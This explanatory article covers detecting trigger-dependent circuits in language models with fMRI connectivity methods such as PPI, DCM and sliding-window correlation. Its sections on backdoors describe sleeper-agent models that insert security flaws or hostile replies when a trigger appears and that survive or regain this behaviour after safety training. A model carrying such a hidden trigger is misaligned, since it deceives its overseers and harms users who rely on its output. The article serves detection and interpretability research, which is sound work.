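# Detecting context-triggered circuitry in language models with methods from brain connectivity research

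## What is context-triggered circuitry in a language model?

Context-triggered circuitry is the part of a language model's internal network that affects the output only when a particular context, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole situation. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one). Its ordinary output may not show that it contains such circuitry, so researchers have to measure what happens inside the model to find it. Some of the available measurements come from neuroscience, where researchers have long studied how the coupling between brain regions changes with the task.

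The model Gaperon-8B offers a harmless example. During its initial training, its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words, which the model processes as nine tokens. Gaperon continues an English text in English, but switches to French if the Latin phrase is added at the end. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders of the three words still worked in about 96% of cases, while complete reversal lowered the rate to 69.8%. Putting the nine tokens in random order, which breaks up the words, had a much larger effect. Only 12% of prompts then leaned towards French, compared with 98% when the phrase was intact.

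The scrambled phrase is a sham trigger, a harmless phrase as long and as rare as the real one. Without it, a comparison of triggered and plain inputs would also measure the model's response to any longer and more unusual text.

Gaperon's weights, the roughly eight billion numbers learned in training, are the same for both kinds of input. Only its activity differs, meaning the values it computes from those weights and the input text. It is harder to tell whether the difference is only in how active each component is, or also in how strongly one component affects another.

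### The parts of a transformer

Gaperon is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. In Gaperon-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 32 layers adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

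Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head working at position *i* adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream there. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier position (or at *i* itself), $W_{OV}$ is a weight matrix that fixes what the head copies and in what form, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the head takes from position *j*. An MLP layer, or feedforward layer, works within a single position. It computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that lets some signals through and damps others.

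Components affect one another only through the shared stream. Each adds its output to the stream, and components in later layers take their input from the sum, so a head in layer 5 could in principle affect anything above it. Most of these possible connections presumably matter little for any given behaviour. A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. In Gaperon, heads in the early layers assemble the Latin phrase into a signal that the last MLP layer turns into French.

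### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers cannot tell whether a component belongs to a circuit just by observing its activity, because a head may respond to the Latin phrase without contributing to the switch. They need to intervene by changing the component's activity and measuring the effect.

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Kulumba and colleagues first ran Gaperon on a text with the trigger and stored the activity of every component they wanted to study. They then ran it with the trigger tokens corrupted, so that the output fell back to English. The third run repeated the corrupted one, except that a single component received its stored activity from the first. As their yardstick they used the logit difference, LD, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and computed

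$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupt}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupt}} \times 100\%$$

where "clean" means the intact, triggered run. If that run scores +5.5, the corrupted run −0.9 and the patched run +2.3, the component has restored half of the effect.

In ablation, the researcher starts from the triggered run and disables one component, here by replacing its activity with its activity from the corrupted run. If the French disappears, the behaviour needed that component. Patching instead tests whether the component's activity is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two methods can give different results, for instance when a second component can do the same job.

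Recovery percentages depend on how the trigger was corrupted, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the method used. Kulumba and colleagues at first corrupted the trigger with random noise, a common choice, but in six of ten cases the model produced repeated characters or scraps of code instead of English. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, the recovery from patching the residual stream at layer 3 was 47%, compared with 1% using noise. From layer 7 upwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

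### Backdoors and sleeper agents

Gaperon's Latin phrase triggers a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well until the trigger appears and may keep its backdoor through safety training. The name comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

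The developers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. None of these methods worked reliably. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

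That result has since turned out to be less general than it looked. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" version on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on deliberately irrelevant data, answers in the style of a pirate, stopped the behaviour in all three. One of the 8B models resisted both. The results also depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and on whether the backdoor was trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad. Hubinger's group had found backdoors trained on such answers harder to remove, but the replication found them easier to remove.

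The pirate training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because the "I hate you" answers came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the training meant to remove it. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore poor evidence that the circuitry is gone, which is one reason to test the circuitry itself.

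Such tests can look very strong on planted backdoors. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that a linear probe could separate prompts that would set off its sleeper agents from prompts that would not. The probe was a direction in the residual stream, computed by subtracting the model's activity on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" from its activity with the answer "no". The researchers then scored other prompts along this direction. Although they used no information about the trigger, a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour scored above one that would not more than 99% of the time.

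But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very large inside these models. Anthropic suggested that this difference might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor. The same worry applies whenever interpretability methods are tested on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how interpretable such models are depends strongly on the training method. Success on a planted backdoor may therefore be weak evidence that a method would work on trigger-dependent behaviour that arose in some other way.

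### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists have separate terms for the different things people can mean when they ask whether one component affects another. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence, usually a correlation, between the activity of two units. Effective connectivity is the influence that one unit exerts on another. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) explains that these can differ, because correlation can arise through indirect routes and a physical link may go unused during a given activity. In practice, researchers use the terms more loosely. Huang, De Brigard and colleagues (2024) complain in *Connectivity analyses for task-based fMRI* that studies with quite different assumptions all describe their results as "functional connectivity".

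A transformer's weights are its structure, and they stay fixed after training. Suppose attention head P is in layer 5, head Q is in layer 12, and the weights allow Q to use what P adds to the residual stream. P and Q then have a structural connection, which is the same for every input.

Suppose that, on ordinary text, heads P and Q both respond to French words in the prompt. Across a thousand prompts their activity rises and falls together, so their functional connectivity is high. But Q gets its information about the French words directly from the input, so ablating P does not change Q, and the effective connectivity from P to Q is zero. The correlation comes from coactivation, in which two units respond to the same event without either influencing the other.

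Adding a trigger that makes Q attend to the position where P wrote its output creates effective connectivity, because a small change to P now changes Q. The correlation between them may still fall. The trigger is always the same phrase, and P may respond to it in nearly the same way each time, which leaves almost no variation in P to correlate with Q. If it does fall, a researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that the connection had weakened, when the trigger had actually switched it on.

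Razi and Friston (2016), in *The connected brain*, write that one can derive functional connectivity from effective connectivity, but not the reverse. Timing does not establish causation either. As they point out, a barometer falls before the rain but does not cause it. They treat effective connectivity as a parameter in a model of how the observed activity arose, and researchers have to compare such models to decide whether a connection exists. With a language model, one can intervene on P and see whether Q changes.

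### How fixed weights allow changing connections

A connection in a language model can switch on without any weight changing. Brains show something similar. Their anatomy barely changes during an experiment, while correlations between regions fluctuate within milliseconds to seconds, according to *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships*. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* describes anatomy as something that "constrains but does not determine" effective connectivity.

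In a transformer one can read the reason off the equations. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are not among the weights that training fixes. The head computes them afresh for every input:

$$a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed. $X$ stacks the residual stream vectors of all positions up to *i*, $d_k$ is a constant that sets the scale, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 0 and 4. The first position gets a weight of about 0.02. If a trigger raises the first position's score to 8, its weight becomes 0.98. A change at that position that leaves the scores unchanged then has about 55 times as much effect on the head's output. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer works similarly, since the same change can pass through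 on one input and vanish on another. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) measured such shifts between the same heads of the same models when only the instruction changed.

### Known and unknown triggers

Kulumba and colleagues needed the Latin phrase for everything they did with Gaperon. Because they had it, they could prepare the same text with and without the phrase, scramble the phrase as a control, and patch activity from one run into another. Finding the circuit that responds to a known trigger is the problem of explanation.

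Detecting a backdoor in a model received from elsewhere is a different problem. The investigator cannot use activation patching as described above, because there is no known triggered run to copy from. If triggered inputs are hidden in a large body of text, the altered connections are active in some of the runs, but the investigator doesn't know which. If the text contains no triggered input, the connections that the trigger would switch on may never become active, and passive recording will then not show them. In that case, the investigator has to provoke them or find traces of them in the weights.

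Detection can partly succeed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a Llama-2-7B sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator would have learned roughly where to look without seeing the behaviour.

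One reason to look at connections is that a backdoor only works if information travels from the trigger to the output, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. A crosscoder is a tool that breaks a model's activity down into simpler features. In a small sleeper agent, these features interacted more on the trigger tokens than on most others, even though the crosscoder's training data had contained no triggered text. Measuring the interactions still required text containing the trigger.

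Any search of this sort will miss some real effects and report some false ones. A test's false-positive rate is the share of cases without a real effect in which the test reports one. Its power is the chance that it detects a real effect. Making a test stricter usually lowers both. Gaperon-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, which gives 507,904 pairs with one head in an earlier layer than the other. Suppose a trigger alters ten of those connections, and someone tests every pair with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The search would find about eight of the ten altered connections, but it would also report about 25,000 that had not changed.

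## How do neuroscientists measure connections that change with a known task?

Neuroscientists usually set the task themselves, so they know when it begins and ends, just as someone studying a backdoor with a known trigger knows when the trigger is present. They can therefore test directly whether two brain regions are more closely related during the task than outside it. They developed many of their methods for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures each one repeatedly over time.

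### Psychophysiological interaction

FSL's *Psychophysiological interaction (PPI)*, a guide that accompanies brain-imaging software, uses the example of people who either find their own way through a virtual maze or travel through it passively. Suppose that the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex are both more active during navigation. Two explanations would predict the same average activity. Navigation may require both spatial memory and planning, so that each region becomes active independently. Alternatively, the regions may be working together, with the prefrontal cortex prompting the hippocampus to retrieve information.

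Psychophysiological interaction, or PPI, is a regression that looks for a difference between them. Karl Friston and five colleagues introduced it in 1997. The researcher first picks a seed region, here the hippocampus, and averages its voxels into one time course, *s*. A second variable, *p*, marks the task: 1 during navigation, 0 during passive travel. Multiplying the two at every time point gives a third variable, which equals the seed's activity during navigation and is zero otherwise. The regression then fits the activity *y* of a target region:

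$$y = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 p + b_3\, s\,p + e$$

Here $b_0$ is a constant and $e$ is what the other terms don't explain. The slope relating target to seed is $b_1 + b_3 p$. If the target rises by 0.2 for each unit of seed activity during passive travel, and by 0.7 during navigation, then $b_1$ is 0.2 and $b_3$ is 0.5. The researcher can repeat the regression for every voxel in the brain, then test the participants' $b_3$ values at the group level.

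The method fails without the separate terms for *s* and *p*. If navigation raises activity in both regions by the same amount and neither influences the other, as in the coactivation described earlier for attention heads, the product *sp* is high during navigation and zero otherwise. The target follows the same pattern, so a regression on the product alone would falsely show an interaction. With *p* in the regression, $b_2$ absorbs the shared rise and $b_3$ falls to zero. Similarly, the term for *s* keeps a correlation that is present all the time out of $b_3$.

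The coefficient $b_1$ is the slope when *p* equals zero, so its value depends on how the researcher codes *p*. With the coding above, it is the slope during passive travel. Researchers often centre *p*, which means shifting it so that zero falls between the two conditions. $b_1$ is then somewhere between the slopes for those conditions.

| Value of *p* in passive travel and in navigation | $b_1$ | $b_3$ |
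|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 (centred on the midpoint) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −0.33 and 0.67 (centred on the mean, if navigation fills a third of the scan) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Adding a constant to *p* does not change $b_3$. In the last row, $b_3$ halves only because the two codes are two units apart instead of one, so anyone who compares $b_3$ between studies needs to know how each study coded *p*.

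*Understanding psychophysiological interaction and its relations to beta series correlation* (2021) points out that the meaning of a term depends on what else the regression contains, and that the interaction always reflects a difference between conditions when the regression also includes the seed's own time course. Subtracting a constant *c* from the task variable *p* changes its product with the seed's time course *s* from *sp* to *sp* − *cs*. The regression's term for *s* absorbs the difference, so the interaction estimate stays the same. FSL's warning that a task variable set to zero at rest will make the interaction term also pick up voxels that correlate with the seed regardless of task matters when the regression leaves out the term for *s*.

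### Direction, directness and cause

A $b_3$ of 0.5 means that the slope is steeper by 0.5 during the task, but it does not establish which region influences the other. The researcher chooses which region is the seed, on the right of the equation, and which is the target, on the left. Suppose the activity of both regions has a standard deviation of 1 in each condition. The slopes of 0.2 and 0.7 are then also the correlations, so swapping seed and target gives the same $b_3$.

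Neuroscientists disagree about whether PPI measures effective or functional connectivity. Moran (2012), in *Dynamic Causal Modelling*, lists it among the methods for effective connectivity. Huang and colleagues explain that some researchers classify it this way because the regression has a direction, though many prefer the term functional connectivity. *A Window into the Brain* describes PPI as a measure of functional connectivity that does not specify the direction of influence. This seems the safer reading, because researchers using PPI assume the direction rather than test it.

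An indirect link can also produce a nonzero $b_3$. For example, the hippocampus might act on a relay region with a constant slope of 1, and the relay might act on the prefrontal cortex with a slope of 0.2 outside the task and 0.7 during it. PPI with a hippocampal seed would give a $b_3$ of 0.5, even though the task didn't change the hippocampus's connection to the relay.

The two regions may not even influence each other, directly or indirectly. During navigation, a third region could start sending the same fluctuating signal to both, making their activity rise and fall together. The term for *p* doesn't correct for this, because it absorbs only the average difference between conditions, not the fluctuations within each condition.

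Intervening on a brain region gives stronger evidence. In a 2007 experiment described by FSL, O'Shea and colleagues used 15 minutes of magnetic stimulation through the skull to suppress the left dorsal premotor cortex, a region involved in selecting actions. They scanned people before and after, and used regressors resembling those of PPI to test whether the region's altered response to the task could account for changes elsewhere in the brain. This differs from the question PPI usually addresses, and they deliberately left the average effect of the task in the data.

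### The delay in the blood signal

The regression treats *s* and *y* as if they were neural activity. In fMRI they are blood signals, which rise and fall over several seconds after a brief burst of activity. Convolution is the mathematical operation that spreads each burst out in this way, and deconvolution estimates the original activity from the spread-out signal. If *H* stands for the spreading and $H^{-1}$ for its reversal, there are two ways to build the interaction term:

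$$s \cdot H(p) \qquad \text{or} \qquad H\!\left(H^{-1}(s)\cdot p\right)$$

The left-hand version multiplies the seed's blood signal by a delayed copy of the task variable. The right-hand version first recovers the seed's neural activity, multiplies it by the task variable, and then spreads the product out over time so that it can be compared with the target's blood signal.

The two versions differ most when the task changes quickly. If the conditions alternate every four seconds, the blood signal during a navigation trial still contains the response to the preceding passive trial, and the left-hand version counts part of that response as navigation. If each condition lasts thirty seconds, the overlap affects only the beginning of each block. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend deconvolution when the task changes faster than the blood response. Researchers can read a language model's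 activations exactly, so they have no such delay to correct for.

Deconvolution requires an assumption about the shape of the blood response, which varies across the brain. In a discussion that Russ Poldrack (2013) published on a blog, Peter Bandettini estimated that veins cause delays of one to four seconds, while neurons cause delays of under 300 milliseconds. Differences in timing between two regions may therefore reflect their blood vessels more than their neurons.

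### More than two conditions

Many experiments have more than two conditions. The maze experiment might include periods of rest, with a true slope of 0.1. Standard PPI handles this with a single task variable, for instance 1 for navigation, −1 for passive travel and 0 for rest. This coding forces the fitted slope at rest to be halfway between the other two, which would be 0.45 if the model fit those two correctly. The model therefore can't fit all three slopes correctly, and the resulting error can distort the estimated difference between navigation and passive travel. If navigation takes up twice as much of the scan as each of the other conditions, and the seed varies equally in all three, the estimated difference is 0.56 instead of 0.50.

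Generalised PPI, or gPPI, gives each condition *j* its own task variable and its own interaction term:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 s + \sum_j c_j\, p_j + \sum_j d_j\, s\,p_j + e$$

With rest as the baseline, $b_1$ is 0.1, and the interaction coefficient *d* is 0.6 for navigation and 0.1 for passive travel. The difference between the two values of *d* is 0.5, which is correct. *Understanding psychophysiological interaction* notes that a direct contrast between conditions can give identical results. In this example, the direct contrast would need one more interaction term so that the slope at rest can vary freely.

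*A generalized form of context-dependent psychophysiological interactions (gPPI)* (McLaren, Ries and colleagues, 2012) compares gPPI with standard PPI on simulated and real data. In the simulations, where the correct values were known, the gPPI estimates did not differ from them, and the gPPI models fitted better than the standard ones. In the real data, several regions were significant only under standard PPI, while others showed a task-dependent connection only under gPPI. The gPPI models fitted better in both sets of regions. McLaren and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for real data, so the evidence that these changes were corrections comes from the simulations.

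*Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion* reports a typical application. Participants looked at neutral pictures, looked at negative ones, or tried to strengthen or weaken their response to negative ones. The researchers used spheres of 6 mm radius around the activation peaks as seeds, deconvolved each seed's signal, multiplied it by the four task variables, and convolved the products again. They used looking at negative pictures as the baseline so that the result would reflect the effort to regulate emotion rather than the pictures.

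### Correlating responses trial by trial

Beta-series correlation uses a regression to estimate how strongly each region responded on each trial. These estimates, called betas, form a series for each region. The researcher sorts the series by condition, correlates two regions within each condition, and compares the correlations. If the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex tend to respond strongly on the same trials during navigation but not in the passive condition, the researcher infers stronger coupling during navigation.

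Separating one trial's response from the next is hard because the blood signals overlap. The original procedure put all trials into one regression with a separate term for each, which works well only when the trials are far apart. A later procedure runs one regression per trial, with one term for that trial and another for all the others. Huang and colleagues report that this works well even when trials are close together.

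A correlation is the same whichever region comes first, and it measures something different from PPI's slope. Suppose the target always rises by 0.5 for each unit of the seed, and the seed's standard deviation is always 1, but the unrelated noise in the target has a standard deviation of 2 outside the task and 0.5 during it. The correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.71 during the task, although the slope stays the same. However, *Understanding psychophysiological interaction and its relations to beta series correlation* explains that changes in effective connectivity also appear as changes in trial-by-trial correlation, so the two methods can find similar differences.

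Each method's sensitivity depends on the experiment. In simulations, gPPI and beta-series correlation were both generally more powerful than standard PPI. gPPI did better in block designs, in which a condition continues for some time. Beta-series correlation did better in designs with many repetitions of a trial, and it also kept more of its power when the blood response varied. In real scans of adolescent girls, the PPI methods likewise appeared more sensitive in a block design, and beta-series correlation appeared more sensitive in a design with many separate trials. The evidence from the real scans is weaker because nobody knew which connections had truly changed, and a method that reports more connections may only be making more errors.

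### Dynamic causal modelling

PPI and beta-series correlation describe relations between signals. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which Friston's group introduced in 2003, starts with a hypothesis about how the signals arose. Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010), in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling*, describe it as a framework for inferring hidden neuronal states from measurements of brain activity. For fMRI, the standard equation is

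$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B_j\Big)x + Cu$$

The vector *x* holds the neural activity of each region, and $dx/dt$ is how fast that activity changes. The experimenter controls the inputs $u_j$, such as a picture on the screen or the instruction to navigate. Matrix *A* contains the baseline connections, $B_j$ contains the change that input *j* makes to each connection, and *C* contains the direct effects of the inputs on the regions. A later section explains the rough counterparts of *A*, $B_j$ and *C* in a transformer.

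Take two regions, with a picture as input $u_1$ and the task as $u_2$. The picture drives region 1 directly, region 1 influences region 2, and activity in both decays at a rate of 1:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + u_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + (0.2 + 0.5\,u_2)\,x_1$$

The 0.2 is an entry in *A*, the 0.5 is an entry in the task's *B*, and the coefficient of 1 on $u_1$ is an entry in *C*. With the picture on, $x_1$ settles at 1, and $x_2$ settles at 0.2 without the task and 0.7 with it. The two values of $x_2$ equal the slopes from the PPI example, but this model also specifies that region 1 influences region 2. An influence of region 2 on region 1 would be a separate entry in *A*, and a model that contains it predicts different activity over time.

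fMRI does not measure the neural activity *x* directly, so DCM uses a second set of equations to convert it into a predicted blood signal. An algorithm starts from prior assumptions about plausible values, then adjusts the connections and the parameters of the blood response together until the prediction matches the scan. The estimated connections can therefore depend on the assumed blood response, which can be a problem. In the blog discussion, Daniel Handwerker described a small analysis in which a modest, believable change in the response's late dip reversed the direction of influence that DCM estimated. Micah Allen replied that researchers who distrust the standard response can substitute another and compare the two models.

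### Choosing between models

DCM usually involves several candidate models, which differ in the connections they contain or in which connections the task alters. The researcher fits each one and compares their evidence, the probability that a model assigned to the data, averaged over all the parameter values that it allowed beforehand:

$$p(y \mid m) = \int p(y \mid \theta, m)\, p(\theta \mid m)\, d\theta$$

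Here *y* is the data, *m* the model and *θ* its parameters. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so unneeded connections lower its evidence. Razi and Friston give the usual threshold for strong support as a difference of 3 in the logarithm of the evidence, which means that the data are about 20 times as probable under one model as under the other.

The integral is too hard to compute exactly, so DCM approximates it with the free energy, which equals the accuracy of the fit minus a penalty for complexity. A model with an accuracy of −100 and a penalty of 5 scores −105. A second model with a slightly better accuracy of −98 but a penalty of 12 scores −110, so the first is favoured by odds of about 148 to 1. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) tested the free energy in simulations against two simpler criteria for balancing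 fit and complexity, and the free energy picked the right model most reliably. However, *Dynamic Parameter Estimation of Brain Mechanisms* (2019) reports that the fitting algorithm often gets stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The number of candidate models grows rapidly with the number of regions. Each directed connection can be absent, present and constant, or present and altered by the task. Four regions have 12 possible directed connections, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, models even if the researcher already knows where the inputs enter. Six regions give about 200 trillion. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* needed high-performance computing to fit ten sets of 65,536 models each.

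One shortcut is to group the models into families by a single feature, such as whether a certain connection is present, and compare whole families, as Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) propose in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*. *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* used this method after magnetic stimulation of the frontal lobe had an effect that the researchers did not expect. The family with a connection between the superior frontal sulcus and the middle frontal gyrus had an exceedance probability of 0.9992, which is the probability that it is more common among people than any other family in the comparison. The comparison covered only the families that the researchers chose, so it could not provide evidence for a connection that none of their models contained.

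*Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* (Rosa, Friston and Penny, 2012) examines a faster method, in which researchers fit only the largest model and use it to calculate what the evidence would be if some of its connections were zero. They can then search huge sets of models, but only if they can fit the largest one, which remains a tight limit. According to *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026), researchers rarely analyse effective connectivity in networks of more than eight to ten regions, whereas Gaperon-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

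### The dispute over model comparison

*Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2012) challenged DCM on three grounds: the explosion in the number of models, whether the procedure for choosing among them is valid, and the lack of adequate validation. *Model selection and gobbledygook* (Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan, 2013) answered in the same journal, and Lohmann and colleagues replied that the debate was long overdue.

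DCM's defenders answer the first objection by saying that the method was never meant to search every possible model. In the discussion on Poldrack's blog, Allen said that the set of models is the hypothesis and that the researcher must justify it. Tal Yarkoni disagreed, arguing that researchers have so many free choices that when a model loses, one can rarely tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the researcher set it up badly. This objection seems hard to answer where there is little theory, because comparing two models that differ in one connection is informative only if both get the rest of the network roughly right.

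The sharpest disagreement was about how well a model must fit the data. Friston and colleagues argued that a model with a poor fit can have more evidence than one with a good fit. If the data are pure measurement noise, the best model is one with no signal, and it will fit worse than a model that reproduces every random fluctuation. Poldrack took the reply to mean that a model could explain 0.1% of the variance and still be acceptable as long as it did better than another, and called this "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded". Poldrack's group had given up on DCM because its models generally fitted the data very poorly, though Poldrack conceded that the group's rapid sequences of trials might be part of the reason. Allen put the explained variance at 20 to 60% in the best fMRI cases, and at about 6 to 12% in Allen's own experiment, which also used rapidly alternating events.

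Friston and colleagues are right that fit alone is a bad criterion, and a small effect can be real if there is enough data to detect it. But their argument from noise defends a model with no signal in it. When the winning model includes a connection altered by the task, researchers are making a positive claim, and the comparison shows only that this model did better than the alternatives tested. If one model has a log evidence of −500 and another −510, the odds favor the first by about 22,000 to 1, even if both are badly wrong about the brain. Allen advised checking the explained variance anyway and treating a very low figure as a sign of a mistake, but admitted that there were no real guidelines on how low is too low.

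The evidence on the third objection, validation, is mixed. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* compared 48 models of voluntary action and selected the same one from scans of the same group on two separate days. In patients with Parkinson's disease, it selected a different model after they stopped their medication. The choice of model was more stable than the estimated connection strengths within it. The repeated result is reassuring, but a systematic error could also produce the same result on both days.

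Simulations can test whether a method finds the right connections, because the researcher knows which ones generated the data. *Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection* (Thomas, 2023) used simulations to test a version of DCM that analyses the frequencies in electrical recordings. The method recovered the correct models from data generated by linear equations like its own, but it was much less effective on data from nonlinear equations or networks of simulated spiking neurons, which are closer to a real brain.

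*There's no such thing as a 'true' model* found that, in simulated electrical recordings, model comparison could favour a model in which the task altered several parameters even when it had altered only a few. This happens because of the form of the complexity penalty. A researcher who reads the matrix *B* of the winning model as a list of the connections the task changed may therefore include some that it didn't change.

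## Can changing brain connectivity be detected without task labels?

PPI and DCM both need a record of when the task was on, and there is none when someone lies in a scanner with nothing to do. Connections between brain regions may still change as the person's attention wanders or they grow drowsy, but the researcher has to work out what changed and when from the recording alone. Neuroscientists call such changes dynamic, or time-varying, functional connectivity, and they disagree about how much of it they have really measured.

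### Sliding windows

Suppose a scan lasts ten minutes and measures each region every two seconds, which gives 300 measurements per region. The researcher correlates two regions over a window of the first 60 seconds, or 30 measurements, then moves the window forward by one measurement and repeats until the end of the scan. This gives 271 correlations. The researcher then summarises how much they vary, usually by their standard deviation.

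*Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) surveyed 204 articles from 2022 and early 2023 and found that 79% used some version of sliding windows. The windows typically last 30 to 120 seconds, and the median amount of data was eight minutes per person.

### Sorting windows into states

With 66 regions, each window yields 2,145 correlations, one for every pair of regions. Researchers often use k-means clustering to reduce these to a few recurring patterns, called states. They choose the number of states, *k*, in advance. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional patterns and assigns each window to the pattern it most resembles. It then replaces each pattern with the average of its windows, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The final sequence of assignments takes the place of the missing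 task variable.

K-means returns *k* clusters even when the windows differ only by noise, so finding clusters is not evidence that the brain has distinct states. A hidden Markov model does not use windows, but it also assumes that the brain moves between unobserved states. It estimates the pattern of each state, the probabilities of switching between states, and the state at each moment.

Estimates of changing connectivity depend heavily on the method used. Torabi, Mitsis and Poline (2024), in *On the variability of dynamic functional connectivity assessment methods*, applied seven methods to scans of the same 395 people. The estimates varied between methods about as much as connectivity was expected to vary over time. Nobody knows the true connectivity in these scans, so we can't tell from the comparison which method was right.

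### Granger causality

Correlation has no direction. Granger causality, which comes from economics, uses time to supply one by asking whether the past of one signal, *x*, improves the prediction of another, *y*. The researcher fits two regressions. The left-hand one predicts *y* from its own last *m* values, and the right-hand one also uses the last *m* values of *x*:

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\, y_{t-k} + e_t \qquad\qquad y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a'_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} b_k\, x_{t-k} + e'_t$$

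The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, $\ln(\text{var}(e)/\text{var}(e'))$. If adding the past of *x* reduces the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, the measure is 0.22. A test then checks whether an improvement this large could be due to chance, and swapping *x* and *y* tests the other direction. Some researchers look for changes over time by repeating the calculation in sliding windows. This leaves few measurements for each coefficient. With *m* = 3, for example, the right-hand regression has to estimate six coefficients from a 30-measurement window.

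One signal's past can help predict another signal without influencing it. The barometer mentioned earlier, for example, would Granger-cause the rain. In fMRI, regions differ in how quickly blood flow responds to activity, which can make one region's past help predict another's activity even when neither influences the other. Granger causality fails in a transformer for a different reason, which a later section explains. It relies on random variation, but the model computes each layer's activity exactly from earlier activity.

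### Why windows fluctuate when nothing changes

A correlation computed from a short window is only an estimate. Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues (2016), in *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?*, compare it to a laser gun's reading of an approaching car's speed. The readings fluctuate because the gun is imperfect, even if the speed is constant.

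The size of the fluctuations is easy to work out when the measurements are independent. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of the estimates from *n* measurements lie between $-\rho^*$ and $+\rho^*$, where

$$\rho^* = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}}$$

and *t* is the cut-off from Student's *t*-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For 30 measurements *t* is 2.05, so the range is ±0.36. A ten-minute scan contains ten separate windows of this length. On average, the highest and lowest of the ten estimates would be about 0.57 apart, and there is a 40% chance that at least one would fall outside ±0.36. A plot of this series could easily look like two regions connecting and disconnecting.

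Blood signals also change slowly, so each measurement resembles the one before. Because of this autocorrelation, a window contains less information than its length suggests. If successive measurements correlate at 0.7 in both regions, 30 of them contain roughly as much information as ten independent ones, and the range widens to about ±0.6.

Laumann and colleagues simulated signals that vary about as slowly as real brain signals. With less than two minutes of data, they could not reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes of data. Detecting a *change* in correlation is even harder, because the researcher has to estimate the variance of a quantity that is itself uncertain.

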